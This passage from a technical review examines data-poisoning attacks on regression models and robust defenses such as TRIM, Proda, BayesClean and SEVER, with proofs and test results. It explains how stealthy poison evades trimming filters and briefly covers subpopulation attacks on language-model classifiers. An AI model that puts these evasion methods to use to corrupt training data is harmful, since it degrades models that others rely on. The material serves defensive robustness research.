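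The number of groups grows logarithmically as δ shrinks, so making δ a thousand times smaller adds only 60% to the work. But the number of groups grows exponentially with g. At a 20% poisoning rate, each additional point in the group multiplies the number of groups by about 1.25 once the groups are fairly large.

The researchers also say that the group size, g, must be at least one more than the number of features, and that results become stable only when g approaches the square of that number. They limited the defense tests to the first three to eight features of each dataset because of the computation required. The full house-price data has 275 features, so the smallest permitted group would have 276 points, and Proda would need about 6 × 10²⁷ groups at a 20% poisoning rate. TRIM handled all 275 features in 0.02 seconds.

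One advantage of Proda is predictability, since the user knows the number of groups in advance and that number does not grow with the size of the training set. For data with few features, Proda is a practical way to avoid bad starts.

### Did Proda predict better?

The error figures for Proda are hard to interpret. On bicycle rental data with a 20% poisoning rate, the MSE after Proda was about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹, compared with 0.015 for the clean data. An error that small means the model fits the measured points almost exactly. Wen and colleagues appear to have computed it on the points Proda kept, which is how their algorithm defines the MSE it minimizes. Trimming removes the points that fit worst, so it lowers this number whether or not the model predicts new data any better. On the same measure, TRIM generally did at least as well as Proda until the groups became large.

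The choice of error measure also affects which poisoning rate seems best to assume when the true rate is unknown. Wen and colleagues recommended assuming 20%, which they considered a realistic upper limit. On house-price data with a true rate of 4%, Proda had an MSE of 0.002 when it assumed 20% and 0.012 when it used the correct rate, so discarding too many points seemed to improve the model. Müller and colleagues measured error on separate test data and found that overestimating the poisoning rate made TRIM's predictions worse. Their test is more relevant because a defense is supposed to protect predictions on new data.

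Underestimating the share of poisoned data hurt TRIM's performance on both measures. When Wen and colleagues assumed a poisoning rate of 10% and the true rate was 20%, the MSE on house prices was 0.075. This was two and a half times the clean-data figure of 0.03, but below the 0.10 they reported without a defense.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested TRIM and Proda again in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. They found that in most cases both methods did well at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones. The test settings make this result hard to compare with the earlier ones. Both methods discarded 40% of the points throughout, while the true poisoning rate ranged from 0 to 45%. Proda also used groups of five points on datasets with 13 to 88 features, although its own rule requires groups of at least 14 points for 13 features and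 89 for 88 features.

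## Attacks that blend in, and methods with stronger guarantees

OptP and Flip, the attacks in the tests so far, push many poisoned responses to the ends of the allowed range, where TRIM can find them easily. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would keep the poisoned points close to the clean ones. Jagielski and colleagues expected such points to do little harm, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues made them the focus of their 2026 study.

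### Why TRIM keeps poison that resembles clean data

Suppose 1,000 clean points scatter around a true line, with normally distributed residuals whose standard deviation is σ. The attacker adds 250 points with ordinary features and places each one exactly σ above the line. About 317 of the clean points lie more than σ from the line.

Suppose TRIM is given the exact number of poisoned points and starts from the true line. It discards the 250 points with the largest residuals, all of which are clean. Refitting to the rest raises the line by 0.25σ. The largest residuals now belong mostly to clean points below the line, so TRIM discards more of those in the next round and the line rises again. The line settles about 0.44σ too high, whereas ordinary least squares on all 1,250 points would give a line only 0.2σ too high.

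The harm is modest in absolute terms, as the 2018 paper predicted, but TRIM has made it almost five times as large. On the clean data, the MSE of TRIM's final line is about 19% above the true line's, while the undefended line's is 4% above.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give a similar example with clean points scattered around the line y = 0.8x. They simply limited how extreme the poisoned points could be. TRIM rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones, and its line was farther from the clean model than the line fitted without a defense.

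### An attack that trades damage for stealth

Their full attack uses optimization to choose the poisoned points that maximize

d × (error of the trained model) − (1 − d) × (risk of detection)

The weight d runs from 0 to 1. At d = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at d = 0.1 almost only about stealth. The researchers rescale the damage and stealth terms so that neither dominates. Without this rescaling, the poisoned points jumped from obvious outliers to inliers as d fell.

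They measure the risk using two lines parallel to the clean model, one residual standard deviation above it and one below. They compute the poisoned points' mean squared distance from each line and multiply the two. For a single point with residual u, the risk is proportional to (u² − σ²)², which is zero at u = σ and u = −σ and rises steeply beyond them. By this measure, the stealthiest poison is about where the attacker put it in the example above. A point exactly on the clean line would be even harder to spot but would not move the line.

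The attacker knows the training data and the model but designs the attack for training with no defense, so the attack is not adaptive. An attack tailored to TRIM might do more damage.

The researchers tested linear models on four datasets: Lending Club loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The training sets ranged from 253 to 9,868 points. They also tested small neural networks on the loan and heart disease data. Poisoned points replaced clean ones, up to a poisoning rate of 45%. That is far above the 20% limit of the 2018 tests, but the researchers argue that it is realistic for data from sensors. Many devices come from the same few suppliers and share flaws, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many more with little extra effort.

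They compared TRIM with Huber regression and with SEVER, a defense that Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors introduced in *Sever* (2018). SEVER looks at each point's gradient, which measures how strongly and in which direction the point pulls the model's weights, and removes points whose gradients stand out. The measure of success was the defense gain:

gain = 100% × (test error without defense − test error with defense) / test error without defense

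A gain of 50% means that the defense halved the error, and a gain of −100% means that it doubled it.

Even at d = 1, with no attempt at stealth, some defenses helped only at low poisoning rates, such as below 15%, and made the model worse at higher rates. At d = 0.1, most defenses had a negative gain. Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except the appliance data. On the loan data, the defenses generally protected neural networks even less than they protected linear models.

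TRIM's poor results in these tests are partly due to its fixed 40% cut, which discards good data when the poisoning rate is low. But TRIM also fails in the example above, where it is given the exact number of poisoned points.

The gain compares two models under the same attack, so a negative gain does not mean that a defender is better off without TRIM. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues come close to concluding that it does when they call such defenses not worth deploying. An attacker facing an undefended model has less need to hide and could use an attack as damaging as OptP. The stealthy versions of the new attack did less damage to undefended models than the open version. A fairer test would compare the worst attack on a model with TRIM to the worst attack on a model without it, but the study does not include one.

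### BayesClean: judging residuals by the model's uncertainty

The same researchers proposed a defense of their own, BayesClean, which needs no estimate of the number of poisoned points. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a probability distribution over the possible weights instead of a single best set. Each prediction then has a mean and a variance. For a point with features x, the variance is

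noise variance + xᵀΣx

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the distribution over the weights. The second term represents uncertainty about the model, and it normally shrinks as data accumulates. But BayesClean also estimates the noise from the training data, so poisoned points that fit badly make the total variance grow.

BayesClean accepts points within half a predictive standard deviation of the mean prediction, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, the researchers discarded the flagged points too. (The rule as printed compares the size of the response with the size of the shifted prediction. It would accept a response of 0 where the model predicts 10, so it does not match the interval that the text describes.)

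In the example with 250 poisoned points, the undefended line is 0.2σ too high, which leaves the poison 0.8σ above it. BayesClean's cutoff of half a predictive standard deviation is about 0.49σ, so it removes every poisoned point, along with about 631 of the 1,000 clean ones. The 369 that remain are those closest to the shifted line, and a line refit to them is still about 0.18σ too high. That error is much smaller than TRIM's 0.44σ but only slightly smaller than the 0.2σ with no defense.

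The narrow band would also make BayesClean discard well over half of a clean dataset, because about 62% of normally distributed residuals are larger than half a standard deviation in absolute value. BayesClean doesn't require a guess at the poisoning rate, but its fixed thresholds still largely determine how much data it discards.

In a synthetic test, TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points but began to miss some of them when the poisoning rate reached about 24%. BayesClean still filtered out the poison at 30%. The researchers think that at high rates the model shifts so far toward the poison that clean points have errors at least as large as those of poisoned points. On the real datasets, BayesClean was competitive with TRIM, SEVER and Proda when there was little poison and the attack wasn't stealthy. It did better than most defenses once the rate passed roughly 20% to 30%, including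 against stealthy attacks.

DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), which relies on a small set of data known to be clean, also did well, except on Boston house prices. The researchers did not design an attack against BayesClean itself. Someone who knew its thresholds could try to place poisoned points inside the accepted band.

### TRIM outside ordinary regression

A database index tells the system where to find a record. A learned index uses a model to predict a record's position from its key, such as an ID number. The simplest such model is a linear regression of each key's rank on its value. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) showed how to poison this kind of index by repeatedly inserting whichever new key raises the error most. Adding ten poisoned keys to 90 clean ones multiplied the MSE by 7.4, and in larger synthetic tests the MSE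 of a single regression grew by a factor of up to 100. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) later confirmed in experiments that this greedy method is close to the strongest possible attack.

Kornaropoulos and colleagues argued that TRIM would not stop the attack, but they did not run TRIM against it. TRIM would probably struggle because the attacker chooses only the key. The rank follows automatically, so a poisoned point cannot have the very wrong response that TRIM is designed to detect. The greedy attack also tends to insert keys where clean keys are already dense, which makes poisoned and clean keys hard to tell apart.

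TRIM's setup does not fit the problem either. It assumes that poisoning leaves the clean points unchanged, but each inserted key adds one to the rank of every larger key. The poisoned keys are also stored in the database, so a model trained only on the clean keys would predict the records' old positions unless the database removed the poisoned keys too.

A second test, on classifiers, came from *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), which studied attacks that reduce a model's accuracy on one group of similar cases and leave its accuracy on the rest almost unchanged. Two of the four researchers, Jagielski and Oprea, had helped create TRIM. In one version of the attack, the attacker sorts data into 100 clusters and adds mislabeled points from one of them to the training set. The attacker needs data similar to the training set but not access to the training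 set itself.

For classifiers, TRIM keeps the points with the lowest loss rather than those with the smallest squared residuals. The researchers told it the exact number of poisoned points and let it run for at most five rounds. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for four groups in a face-image dataset when poisoned points outnumbered the group's genuine points two to one.

| Group | No defense | TRIM | SEVER |
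|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM completely undid the damage for the first group but made it slightly worse for the fourth. On film reviews, it did not help one language model and reduced the damage to another by only about 8%.

A small synthetic example shows one way this can happen. It has three groups of 20 genuine points, and the attacker adds 30 poisoned points to the second. The poisoned points outnumber the genuine ones in that group, so the model learns the wrong label for it. The group's genuine points then have the highest losses, and TRIM removes them.

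Jagielski, Severi and colleagues also proved that some classifiers are unavoidably vulnerable to such attacks. If n training points come from k separate groups, the smallest group has at most n/k points, and an attacker needs no more than that many poisoned points. With 10,000 points and 100 groups, this is at most 100 poisoned points, or α = 0.01. Under this attack, any learner that treats each group separately has less than a 50% chance of producing the classifier it would have produced from clean data.

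The theorem does not cover ordinary linear regression, which fits one line to all groups. Real classifiers do not keep groups fully separate either, and no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy. But a similar effect produces the flat line in the earlier twelve-point example, where two poisoned points outweigh the only two clean points that determine the slope.

### Later proofs for iterative trimming

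Theorem 2 in the 2018 paper assumes nothing about the clean data, but it applies only to a global optimum, which TRIM may not find. Later researchers assumed more about the data and proved results about the model that the algorithm actually returns.

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, analyzed almost the same loop as TRIM's, usually starting from a fit to all the points. Let eₜ be the distance between the true weights and the weights after round t. If an attacker corrupts responses in any way but leaves the features alone, then with high probability

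eₜ₊₁ ≤ ½eₜ + (a term proportional to the noise σ)

Without noise, the distance at least halves in every round, so ten rounds reduce it by a factor of more than 1,000. With noise, the distance may stop shrinking once it is comparable to σ. In experiments with 100 features and strong noise, adding more data did not reduce the error.

The proof requires the algorithm to keep fewer points than there are clean ones, and the share of clean points to exceed a threshold. It also requires every large subset of the data to determine all the weights about equally well. This excludes the rare yes-or-no features for which trimming can discard the only informative points.

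Shen and Sanghavi also tried the method on neural networks, where the proof does not apply. They had noticed that networks fit clean examples sooner than bad ones, so they often stopped training early before ranking the examples by loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they gave 40% of the images systematically wrong labels. Trimming raised accuracy from 62.03% to 81.01%, compared with 90.14% for a network trained only on the correctly labeled images.

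A sharper result came from Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*. They proved that for linear regression with normally distributed noise, the error in the weights is at most a constant times

σ × r × ln(1/r)

where r is the share of corrupted responses. Some earlier bounds for iterative trimming were proportional to σ alone and did not shrink as r fell. Another was proportional to σ√r, which shrinks more slowly than the new limit. Apart from the constant, the new limit is 0.13σ at r = 4% and 0.046σ at r = 1%. No method can do better than a constant times σr, so trimming is close to the best possible in this setting.

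Their version first discards the points with the largest responses, then alternates between selecting and refitting as TRIM does. It may still miss the global optimum, but they proved that it can only stop close to the true weights, so it cannot stop at a bad solution like the slope of 0.359 in the five-point example. This holds with high probability if there is enough data, r is below some small constant, and extreme feature values are rare.

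The formula also explains why stealthy poison can do only limited harm when its features are ordinary. Such poison is disguised as noise, so it can do less harm when the data are less noisy. In the same setting, the best previous bound was for Huber regression. It is slightly better than the bound for trimming, with the square root of ln(1/r) in place of ln(1/r). Huber regression's poor results in the 2018 tests are consistent with this bound, because OptP also chooses the features.

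To handle an attacker who can also change features, Awasthi and colleagues add a filter that removes abnormal feature values before trimming. They obtain the same error limits, but the defender has to know the covariance of the clean features (how much each one varies and how they vary together). A defender whose only data may be poisoned will rarely know this.

SEVER can handle corrupted features without that knowledge. It fits a model, finds the direction in which the points' gradients vary most, removes points that are extreme in that direction, and repeats. In least squares, a point's gradient is proportional to its residual multiplied by its feature values. A point with a residual of 0.3 and a feature value of 1 therefore has a slope gradient three times as large as a point with a residual of 0.5 and a feature value of 0.2. TRIM would still discard the second point first, because its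 residual is larger.

The proof in *Sever* assumes that the gradients of the clean points do not vary too widely. Under that assumption, SEVER has at least a 90% chance of returning a model whose average gradient over the clean data is close to zero, so small changes to the weights could barely improve the fit. The remaining gradient depends on the accuracy of the underlying training method and on a term that grows with the square root of the poisoning rate. Cutting the rate from 4% to 1% only halves that term, whereas the limit for trimming with corrupted responses falls by almost two-thirds.

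In the tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, SEVER mostly followed the same pattern as TRIM and did worse at high poisoning rates. This is consistent with SEVER's guarantee, which weakens as the poisoning rate rises. Stealthy poison is also difficult for SEVER to detect, because a point with a small residual and ordinary features has a small gradient.
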